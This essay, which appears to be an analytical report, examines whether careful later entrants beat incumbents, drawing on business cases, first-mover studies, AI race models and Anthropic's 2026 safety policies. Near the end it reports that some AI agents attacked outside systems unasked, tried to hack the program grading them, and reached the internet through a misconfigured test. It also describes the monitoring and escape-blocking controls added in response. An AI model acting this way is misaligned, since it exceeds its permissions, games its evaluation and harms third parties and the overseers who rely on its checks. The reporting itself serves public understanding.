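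Many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending whenever they like. Anthropic's obligations are much less flexible (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). By November it had committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is roughly 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. The company is not short of money for now, because it raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed its shares that month (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

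OpenAI's low prices may not last either. In the third quarter it spent $2.09 for every dollar of revenue, an adjusted operating margin of −109%. Anthropic spent about 85 cents by its own adjusted measure, though the two companies may exclude different costs.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* describes a model in which a developer may charge a low fee at first so that a customer gains experience with its product and becomes locked in. This strategy works less well if the customer can use that experience with a rival's product. Programmers' quick move towards OpenAI suggests that much of what they had learned with Claude was useful elsewhere.

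That may change as companies build more complicated systems. In Marshall's survey, 69% of the organisations that used OpenAI's agent platform had made it their main one, compared with 38% for Anthropic's. A company that coordinates all its agents with software built around one supplier will find it harder to switch than a programmer who picks a model from a menu.

### Whether customers paid for safety

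Anthropic's founders made safety part of its identity from 2021, but its revenue was still under $400 million in 2024. Revenue then grew twelvefold in the year Claude Code came out. Anthropic's reputation for safety had barely changed, so it cannot explain such a sudden rise, but it may have helped win customers who thought Anthropic's models were about as good as OpenAI's. Kahn's earlier reporting on Salesforce's customers in finance and health care is some evidence that it did.

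If most customers had been paying for safety, they should also have been slow to leave when OpenAI cut its prices. But some of Anthropic's customers shifted their spending within months, whereas doctors kept choosing Zantac over the cheaper Tagamet for a decade. Customers who care about safety may have thought that OpenAI's models were safe enough. It is also debatable whether Anthropic is more careful. Spending data cannot separate these explanations because they don't record why businesses bought what they did.

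Reliability probably mattered, at least in the sense of code that works. An engineering team loses hours when a model breaks its software, and will pay for one that does so less often. That kind of reliability is part of the product's quality, but the same team would not necessarily pay more for a model that was harder to misuse in a cyberattack on somebody else.

Fable shows how a safeguard can put customers off. Anthropic told Fable's users that it had to keep their data for 30 days. Kharazian blamed Fable's disappointing sales partly on this requirement, which he said came from regulators, and partly on Fable's price. Keeping the data can help a developer investigate misuse, but customers must risk leaving confidential work on another company's computers, and much of the benefit goes to other people. If regulators did require this, Fable's sales are better evidence of how buyers react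 to such measures than of how careful Anthropic is.

Anthropic also did not present safety to investors mainly as a reason for its sales. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) mentions its commitment to AI safety on the cover page, but Mowshowitz thought the company played down the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices to reduce them. If Anthropic had known that customers were paying extra for safety, it would have had good reason to tell investors. This is weak evidence that customers were not doing so, because companies write such documents cautiously to avoid being sued.

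### How other later entrants have done

Google held back too, but it has recovered in the consumer market, though it does not lead in business. That recovery makes it hard to blame Claude's small share of consumers on the 2022 delay alone. Google also profits when Anthropic does well, because it owns a stake in the company and sells Claude.

Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is a useful comparison because it took fewer precautions. It started in 2023 and released its chatbot, Grok, that November. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts. The next day xAI launched Grok 4 without the safety report that its main rivals usually publish with a new model, and didn't publish one until August. Musk also built enormous data centres quickly, so neither caution nor a lack of computing power held xAI back.

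In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses still paid xAI, far fewer than paid Anthropic or OpenAI. Like Bing in search, xAI shows that an entrant can avoid most of the burden of being careful and still trail.

xAI's business is growing quickly, though. Its share of Ramp's businesses had been only 4.1% a month earlier. Kharazian thinks xAI could follow Anthropic's path, because it too began with a good coding tool and then released a popular agent for other work. If he is right, Anthropic's route into the market did not depend on being careful, since a less careful company can also take it.

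Safe Superintelligence has taken the opposite approach to xAI. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so that commercial pressure could not distract it. Investors gave it $1 billion within three months and valued it at $32 billion the following year. As far as is publicly known, it still has no product on sale. It must therefore rely on investors for the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic partly pay for with sales, and it has no customers who could find faults in a product by using it.

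## What decided these cases, checked against studies of many markets

Eight of the fourteen entrants in the table below passed the incumbent, if Anthropic's lead in revenue counts. Of those eight, only Chrome and probably Waymo were more careful than the company they passed. Three of the six entrants that fell short were also more careful than the incumbent. Care seems to have decided few of these contests either way.

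| Entrant and incumbent | Was the entrant more careful? | Was it better at the main task? | Who bore the harm? | Could buyers see it? | Did the incumbent reduce it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MySpace, Friendster | No | Yes | None at issue | – | – | Won by 2005 |
| Facebook, MySpace | Partly | Yes, for students | Teenage users | Partly, through the press | Yes, on paper | Won in the US in 2009 |
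| Google, AltaVista | No | Yes | None at issue | – | – | Won in the early 2000s |
| Chrome, Internet Explorer | Yes | Yes | Mostly users | Partly | Yes | Won in 2012 |
| Boeing, de Havilland | Little sign | Yes | Passengers | Yes | Yes, after four years | Won from 1958 |
| Waymo, Cruise | Probably | Unclear | A pedestrian | Regulators could | Not in time | Won after October 2023 |
| Zantac, Tagamet | Little sign | About equal | Patients | Doctors could | No | Won in 1988 |
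| Anthropic, OpenAI | Disputed | Yes, for coding | Often outsiders | Seldom | Unclear | Ahead in revenue, behind in users |
| OS/2, Windows | Modestly | No | Users | Yes | Yes | Lost |
| DuckDuckGo, Google | Yes | No | Users | Hardly | Little pressure to | Lost |
| Cardano and peers, Ethereum | Yes, at first | No | Depositors | Yes | Yes | Lost |
| Bing, Google | No | No | None at issue | – | – | Lost |
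| Solana, Ethereum | No | Only on speed and fees | None at issue | – | – | Distant second |
| xAI, OpenAI | No | No | None at issue | – | – | Well behind so far |

### What separated the winners from the losers

Most winners did their main job better than their rivals, and none was clearly worse. Google found more useful pages than AltaVista, and a Boeing 707 carried about twice as many passengers as a Comet. The exception was Zantac, which healed ulcers about as well as Tagamet but won because it had fewer drug interactions and better salesmanship. The careful entrants that lost lacked something buyers needed more than safety. OS/2 had too few programs, Cardano and its peers had too little trading, and DuckDuckGo's results were no better than Google's.

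Knowing who won makes it easy to conclude that the winner had the better product. That judgement is fair for Google and Boeing because people could assess their products at the time. Anyone could compare two pages of search results in 1999, and Pan American ordered 707s three years before they carried a passenger. The judgement is less certain for Ethereum, because much of what made it better was that people were already using it. Calling it better at the main task is therefore close to saying again that it was ahead.

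Tagamet's visible harm to buyers helped Zantac, but visible harm was not enough to displace Windows or Ethereum. The harm also had to outweigh the difficulty of switching. OS/2 failed because leaving Windows meant giving up most PC software, which was far worse than an occasional crash. Leaving Google takes almost no effort, but most people had no reason to switch because they saw no harm in staying and no better results elsewhere. Tagamet's drug interactions were also a modest harm for most patients, but a doctor could avoid them just by prescribing a different drug.

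Cruise's riders never had to weigh any of this. The harm fell on somebody else, and the state took away the company's permits.

The incumbent's ability to make its product safer later mattered most when safety was the challenger's main selling point. Windows and Ethereum took years to match what their challengers offered, but they kept their users in the meantime, and the challengers then had little left to advertise. MySpace, Microsoft's browser team and de Havilland also made their products safer, but their rivals had other advantages and overtook them anyway. SmithKline could not fix Tagamet's drug interactions without selling a different molecule.

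### Cases that fit badly

Waymo was a later entrant only in San Francisco. Facebook's closed networks had attractions besides safety, and nobody can say how many users each one brought in. Anthropic has led for two quarters on one measure, but even a longer lead can be lost, as MySpace's was after about four years in the United States.

Buyers had reason to think Zantac and the 707 were each safer than their rivals in some respect, but there is little sign that Glaxo or Boeing gave up time or money to make them safer. The two cases therefore help show whether safety attracts buyers, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a company can spend extra time and money on care and still catch up.

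In the five remaining contests, the entrant was probably, or at least modestly, more careful. Chrome and Waymo won, and the other three entrants lost. Even if these were a random sample, two wins in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The sample is not random, because people remember contests between companies that grew large. A start-up that ran out of money before anyone noticed it would be missing from the table, whether it was careful or careless.

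### The pioneers that surveys missed

Researchers who study first-mover advantage made a similar mistake for years. Much of their early evidence came from PIMS, a database built from surveys of existing businesses. According to Tellis and Golder's *First to Market, First to Fail* (1996), pioneers in that data held about 30% of their markets, early followers 19% and late entrants 13%. These figures suffer from survivor bias because the surveys left out pioneers that had gone out of business. Firms also classified themselves, and 52% said they were pioneers, including several competitors in the same market.

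For *Pioneer Advantage* (1993), Golder and Tellis used articles and books written as each market developed instead of the survey. They traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. Sources from the time can correct memory. A financial magazine of the 1960s called Howard Johnson's the "pioneer in restaurant franchising", though most people today would guess McDonald's.

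They could identify the first seller in 36 of the 50 categories. In 17 of those, or 47%, the pioneer's brand had disappeared from the category. The 19 surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19%, and only four still led their markets. Counting the failures as zero lowers the average share to 10%, about a third of what the surveys had suggested.

Their results for early leaders are more relevant here. They define an early leader as the firm with the largest share when sales of the new product start to grow quickly, which is roughly the first capable incumbent. Early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, or 19 years in categories that began before the Second World War and five years in later ones. Only 8% of early leaders failed, and 53% were still ahead when the study ended.

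The high failure rate among pioneers therefore gives a company chasing OpenAI little reason for optimism, because many of those pioneers resembled SixDegrees, the social network that closed before most people had friends online. How often early leaders lost their lead is a better guide. Of the 36 early leaders, 17 eventually lost it, and in categories that began after the war, nine of 16 did. Overtaking a capable leader was not rare, although some of these leaders had been in business for a century, which gave their rivals plenty of time.

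These figures depend on how researchers define each market. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a late entrant in copiers, because 3M had been selling one since 1950 and about 30 manufacturers were in the business by 1959. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper, which they consider a separate market. Golder and Tellis had already argued against this kind of objection. If researchers may define a market narrowly enough, they wrote, every leader becomes the pioneer of something, and no evidence could count against first-mover advantage.

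The choice of categories probably favoured the pioneers. Twelve categories came from a list of brands that led their markets in 1923, most of which still led in 1983. Another seven had brands famous as pioneers, such as Polaroid and Xerox, though the research then showed that some of these had not been first. Nine pioneers failed in the other 17 categories, which were all fairly recent consumer goods.

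### Evidence that going first pays

Robinson and Min (2002) compared 167 pioneers with 267 early followers and found that the pioneers were more likely to survive. They used the *Thomas Register*, an annual buying guide to American manufacturers, to find industrial goods markets that began between the 1960s and the 1980s.

| Still in the market after | Pioneers | Early followers |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 87% | 70% |
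| Ten years | 66% | 48% |

Part of the difference comes from the time a pioneer spends without a rival to drive it out. Robinson and Min therefore also counted from the year the first follower arrived, which reduced the pioneers' lead after ten years from 18 percentage points to seven. They still found an advantage in a statistical model that allowed for other differences, such as whether the firm was new and how fast its industry was growing.

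The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Robinson and Min's pioneer survival rate of 66% after ten years could easily fall to Golder and Tellis's 53% over a longer period. Golder and Tellis also counted firms that sold only locally, such as the Brooklyn brewer of an early light beer. Robinson and Min used the *Thomas Register*, which mostly lists firms with regional or national sales, and those firms usually have a product that works. They also studied only markets that lasted at least ten years, which excluded pioneers whose markets died out sooner.

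Many of their markets were also narrow. One was for animal access doors, which the guide later merged with other access doors. The first company to sell such a door takes a smaller risk than the first to sell a computer. *Order of market entry and survival risk*, Min's dissertation under Robinson at Purdue University, separates markets for improvements on familiar products from markets for really new ones. Pioneers outlasted early followers in the first kind (184 pioneers and 298 followers) but did no better in the second (55 and 101). Chatbots that could write essays and code were probably closer to the second kind.

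*Creating and Surviving in New Industries*, which covers about a century of American innovations, also found that the earliest group of entrants survived best, but that the order of entry within that group made no difference. OpenAI and Anthropic began offering their chatbots less than four months apart, so they might belong to the same group, in which case the order of their launches would matter little.

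### Why the measure of success matters

By the late 1990s, studies of first-mover advantage had produced conflicting results. In a 1997 *Management Science* paper, *Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Research Methods*, VanderWerf and Mahon tested whether researchers' methods affected their findings. Tests that measured success by market share were much more likely to find an advantage than tests that used profit or survival. The same was true of tests that ignored the strength of competing firms and tests on industries the researchers had picked individually. Tests that used none of the practices critics had questioned found an advantage no more often than expected by chance.

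Tsuchihashi and Hamada (2014), in *A Systematic Assessment of First-mover Advantages*, reviewed 31 articles containing 261 tests and found the same pattern.

| Measure of success | Tests | Found an advantage | Found a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | 91 | 85% | 2% |
| Profit | 41 | 66% | 5% |
| Survival | 17 | 41% | 29% |

The percentages are less reliable than they look, because one article can supply many tests of the same data. All 17 survival tests, for example, came from five articles. Still, it makes sense that early entrants look better when measured by market share, since a pioneer starts with the whole market and takes time to lose it. Profits can show a different pattern. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a study by Boulding and Christen in which pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years but less after that, because their costs were higher.

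VanderWerf and Mahon found little sign that survivor bias had affected the results, which seems to contradict Golder and Tellis. One possible explanation is that followers fail too. Leaving out failed companies makes pioneers look more successful than they were, but it does the same for followers, so the difference between them may hardly change. Survivor bias would then badly distort estimates of a pioneer's chances but have less effect on comparisons between pioneers and followers.

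Lieberman and Montgomery also conclude that order of entry usually matters less than price and advertising. Zantac's history fits this, since sales visits seem to have helped it more than its lower risk of drug interactions.

### When technology and markets move quickly

Suarez and Lanzolla argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2005 that a first mover's prospects depend on how fast the technology and the market are changing. Lieberman and Montgomery described the four combinations of fast and slow change and gave an example of each.

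| | Market grows slowly | Market grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Technology changes slowly | Lasting advantage likely (Scotch tape) | Lasting advantage likely for a firm that can serve the growing demand (sewing machines) |
| Technology changes fast | Advantage unlikely, even briefly (digital cameras) | Quick gains possible, lasting advantage unlikely (personal computers) |

AI belongs in the same category as personal computers, which is encouraging for later entrants. A later test supports the theory. According to UCLA Anderson Review, Gomez, Lanzolla and Maicas found in 2016 that Europe's pioneers in second-generation mobile phone service lost their advantages in market share and profit when the third generation arrived.

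Windows does not fit this theory well. Personal computers changed very fast, and the companies that made them rose and fell, but Microsoft kept its lead in operating systems. Network effects alone do not explain that lead. *First in, First out*, a study of 45 office products and consumer durables, found that network effects shortened pioneers' survival on average, though they lengthened it for radical or technically advanced products.

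Compatibility may account for the difference. Wang and colleagues, as reported by Lieberman and Montgomery, found that strong network effects protect a pioneer when its product works with the previous generation but not with rivals' products. Windows, for example, ran old MS-DOS programs, while programs written for Windows did not run properly elsewhere. Stronger network effects weaken the pioneer when its product works with rivals' products but not with the previous generation. Programmers who can send the same request to Claude or ChatGPT are closer to this second situation, at least until their employers build large systems around one supplier.

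Lieberman tested the idea on internet companies in a 2007 paper, *Did First-Mover Advantage Survive the Dot-Com Crash?* According to *First movers*, an article from the Swiss bank Julius Baer, he looked at a wide range of online markets and concluded that being first brought very little advantage unless certain other conditions were present. Amazon and eBay were successful first movers, while Google and Facebook were followers. He credits eBay's success to network effects, since more bidders attracted more sellers, and Amazon's partly to its patented one-click ordering.

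The paper deserves only modest weight. Lieberman told UCLA Anderson Review that he abandoned it because he kept running into the problems he had criticised in other people's work. He could not decide whether two firms that entered two days apart were both first movers, or how to treat a firm that was first in one part of a larger market. He now says that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", but also that nobody has worked out how to count the ones that failed.

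### What nobody measured

None of these studies recorded how careful the entrants were. Golder and Tellis recorded who entered each market, when, and with what result. Robinson and Min also included details such as firm size. Neither dataset distinguishes a company that entered two years late because it was testing its product for hazards from one that was late because its engineers were slow.

Tellis and Golder come closest in a later book. In an extract published by MarketingProfs, they say that the race to be first often leads companies to launch incomplete and flawed products. But a flawed product is not necessarily dangerous, and they did not test whether more careful rivals did better. *First to Market, First to Fail* gives five causes of lasting leadership, none of which is safety: vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and the use of existing assets.

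Kellogg Insight's *The Second-Mover Advantage* (2013) describes research by Shankar and Carpenter, who argue that late entrants do better when buyers can judge a product by objective standards, such as a car's fuel consumption or safety features, while pioneers do better when quality is a matter of taste, as with champagne. If that is right, a careful AI developer would gain from trustworthy public measurements of harm, much as Waymo gains from published crash rates. Without such measurements, a sales claim can come to be accepted as fact. The same article states that Zantac had fewer side effects than Tagamet, although the standard prescribing guide of the time ranked Tagamet better on side effects. The claim seems to come from Glaxo's sales pitch.

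The studies offer a rough idea of how much a delay hurts a company's chances. Robinson and Min found that early followers were most likely to survive if they entered about two years after the pioneer, late enough to learn from its mistakes. A company that spent those two years on safety might have lost nothing. But those markets opened between the 1960s and the 1980s, and Robinson and Min expected the best delay to be shorter in faster markets. Lieberman and Montgomery cite a study of 46 major innovations in which the average wait for the first rival fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

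Being careful has other disadvantages besides a late launch. DuckDuckGo gives up data on every search for as long as it keeps its privacy promise, and studies of who entered first cannot measure that kind of loss.

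## Whether a later AI developer stays careful while it catches up

A careful developer that overtakes a careless one does little good if it becomes careless while catching up. Models of technology races suggest that close competition pushes every developer to take more risks. Anthropic's record partly fits this pattern. In February 2026 it dropped a promise to stop developing models if it could not make them safe enough, citing competition as one reason. But it also refused terms that the Pentagon demanded, though this did it some harm, and in November 2026 it announced a delay in training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

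### How a shrinking lead affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

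A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable one wins, and its safety level is

safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. The lead is the gap in capability between the first team and the second.

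Suppose the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.6, so the leader's safety is 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just under 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and winning would then be worth about 0.2. Losing is also worth 0.2, because the leader succeeds half the time and the second team values that success at 0.4. The second team therefore gains nothing by taking more risk. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by cutting its precautions and overtaking.

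| Lead (enmity 0.6) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.15 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0 | 0 | 100% |

A challenger that narrows the gap from 0.6 to 0.15 raises the chance of disaster from zero to 75%, even if it never takes the lead. If it then moves 0.15 ahead, the chance is still 75%, because the gap is the same size. Overtaking makes the race safe again only if the challenger builds a large lead.

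The formula covers only the leader, but Armstrong and colleagues also describe how every team trims its precautions a little in response to the others, until none can gain by trimming further. Knowing more about rivals can make this worse. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, and 67% if everybody knows them all. With five fully informed teams, it is 83%.

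Every team in the model has the same values, so no team is careful on principle. But the rules show what a team could achieve by committing to a minimum safety level. If the leader is 0.15 ahead and the challenger is bound to a safety level of at least 0.5, the leader can win with any level below 0.65, instead of having to drop to 0.25. However, the challenger would be tempted to break its promise, because losing to a leader at 0.65 is worth only 0.65 × 0.4 = 0.26 to it, and winning at just under 0.5 is worth almost twice as much. The leader can be safer without risking defeat only if it believes the challenger will keep its promise.

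### Waiting for a rival to go first

Competition does not always make companies rush. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it privately and release it later. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, while private tests catch only some unsafe products. The firm that releases first keeps more of the market, but the other can learn from that release because AI companies build their models in similar ways.

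A calculation in their model shows the value of waiting. Suppose each product has a 30% chance of being unsafe, private tests catch half of unsafe products, and the correlation between the two firms' risks is 0.5. If a firm's product passes its private tests, the firm can lower its estimate of the risk to 18%. That estimate then falls to 8% if its rival has released a product safely, or rises to 48% if the rival's product turned out to be unsafe. Boeing had this kind of advantage when it read the findings on the Comet before the production 707 flew.

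Firms are more likely to rush when going first brings a big advantage and their technologies are similar. As the danger grows, they move from rushing to waiting for each other, and at very high levels of danger neither releases anything in the first period. Some firms rush only because they expect their rival to rush.

A later entrant can therefore sometimes profit from being careful, by waiting to see whether the leader's product is safe. The model assumes that a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That was true of the Comet, but it might not be true of an AI system that had copied itself to other computers. The model also covers only product releases, while an AI company can take risks with AI systems it uses internally.

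### What one company can achieve alone

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much it helps if one company slows down and its rivals do not have to. In its model, three identical companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the value of all three, but each company counts only its own share of that loss. A company that arrives early also has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

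Under a rule that applied to all of them, the companies would accept another month's delay if it cut accumulated hazard, the running total of monthly risk, by at least 0.25 percentage points. A company in the race requires a reduction of about 8.3 points. Ordinary impatience for future earnings accounts for 0.25 of those points, ignoring the danger to the other two companies for 0.5, and the prize for 7.5.

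| Who slows down | Computing power spent on more capable models | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% at each company | 75% |
| One company, alone | 0.06% at one, 35% at the other two | 57% |
| All three, under a common rule | 0.06% at each company | 6% |

The company that slows down on its own achieves 27% of the reduction a common rule would. Its rivals also slow down somewhat, instead of speeding up to take advantage.

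Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The resulting figures are therefore not estimates of the real danger. With a starting figure of 25% instead, a common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 4%.

Two other results weaken the case for a careful entrant. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies in the race instead of three, so a third company's arrival raises the risk considerably. Critics of Anthropic have long made this argument about its decision to compete, although the model can't represent an entrant that is more careful than the others. If all three companies raise their spending on safety from 5% to 25% of computing power, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%, because they feel safe enough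 to race faster.

### People in a simulated race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338, who had played in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more per round. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

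The more often a winner had chosen Unsafe, the higher their risk of losing everything, up to a maximum that the researchers set at 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers registered two main predictions before the experiment, and neither came true. People chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. People did choose Unsafe more often when the maximum risk was 10%, in a version the researchers added later.

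The findings about falling behind come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The rival's last move was the best predictor of a player's next one. In the fullest version of the analysis, among players who had last chosen Safe and were about level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this raises the chance to about 65%.

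Being one step further behind had a smaller effect, raising the same player's chance to about 57%. This effect appeared only when both players had just chosen Safe, and it was barely significant (p = 0.048). It was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimate was that those who were ahead, not behind, were more likely to choose it again. The paper's title therefore claims more than its results support.

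The experiment is better evidence that people match a rival's risk-taking than that they panic when losing. It can't show that competition itself made people reckless, because nobody played without a rival. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas a careless AI company puts other people in danger. But if people copy their rivals' risk-taking, they may also copy their restraint, and Anthropic's strategy partly depends on other companies doing so.

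### The promise to pause

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Some people who had spoken to its leaders believed it had promised not to advance the frontier. Anthropic never published such a promise, and in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on many standard tests.

Anthropic made a formal commitment in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards each level would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a new level before adequate safeguards were ready. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

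Anthropic replaced its earlier policy on February 24, 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also requires reports on the risks of Anthropic's models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases, and a public list of safety goals that are "not hard commitments". In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

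Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its tests often did not show whether a model had become dangerous. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Second, the government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that protecting models from theft by the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

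An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped and others did not, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure, an explanation he called oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic replied that it had never fully defined the higher levels, so it could have kept the old policy in name by setting easy requirements for them, but that this would have defeated the purpose.

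Anthropic's argument fits Gan's finding that one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It says it had hoped that governments would be ready to act together by the time models became so dangerous. Any company could use the same argument to abandon a promise that had become inconvenient, so a rival would hesitate to rely on such a promise.

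Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay its own work if it has a significant lead and can't make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The delay lasts until it can make that case or no longer has the lead. The amount of care depends on the size of the lead, as in the formula of Armstrong and colleagues.

### What the Pentagon dispute cost

In the same week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it refused to drop two limits on the government's use of Claude. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the government could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic had won a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude became the first frontier model authorised for use on the government's classified networks.

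The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Anthropic challenged the label in court, where its executives said the dispute could cost the company billions of dollars in sales.

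The refusal is some of the best evidence that Anthropic will give up business for a principle, because the company knew about the threatened penalties when it refused. The eventual cost is hard to measure, but Anthropic's total revenue more than doubled in the following quarter, so any loss was small compared with its growth. The publicity also helped Anthropic, and Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts within days, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cited Axios.

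Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon's terms and still train its next model as quickly as before. But a long pause in development would threaten its position at the frontier, where its leaders believe it can do the most good.

### Slowing down with others

In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper calling for frontier companies to slow down together, but The Next Web notes that the company stopped short of pausing alone. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the paper said Anthropic would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. A single unwilling competitor could therefore release Anthropic from any obligation to pause. But a pause that nobody could verify might reward companies that cheated.

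Accidents that summer made the subject more urgent. In one test, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including some at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that some Anthropic models, running without their usual safeguards against hacking, got onto the internet through an outside evaluator's badly configured test. The UK's AI Security Institute found separately that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test.

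Both companies tightened their controls. OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and pauses the model if they can't resolve the problem in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, and said it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. It also paused some of its AI work, then resumed most of it under the new safeguards.

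In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that AI was now speeding up its own development and that companies had to slow the growth in its capabilities. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking a wider agreement that included authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the independent evaluators.

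Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei was proposing to slow a race he was winning. A slowdown could protect Anthropic's position, and Amodei had already faced a similar charge over his support for regulation. According to Fortune (2026), he had replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Many of the rules it supported exempted companies below a certain size. This answers the charge as it applies to start-ups, but not as it applies to a large rival trying to catch up.

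On November 30 Anthropic announced that it was already slowing down in two ways. It had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January to address safety and security concerns (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, puts the training delay at six weeks or more and notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's 14-day wait is less than a quarter of that.

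These sacrifices are small, but the company did not make them conditional on anyone else doing the same. Investors seemed untroubled, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project welcomes the announcement but thinks it falls far short. He wants an immediate pause in AI research and development, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose its benefits. He believes developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz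 (2026) complains that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it.

Anthropic loosened its promise while it was catching up with OpenAI in revenue, and slowed down after it had moved ahead. The race model would predict both steps, but the summer's accidents could explain the slowdown equally well, and OpenAI also called for limits on the pace of development.

### How Anthropic compares with its rivals

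Anthropic writes the reports on its models' risks itself. When it announced the new policy in February 2026, it said that its models did not yet require an outside review, though it was running trials of one. By November, according to Amodei, it had begun working with independent evaluators inside the company. Evaluators with such access could check Anthropic's claims about itself, but comparing it with its rivals would require similar access to those companies.

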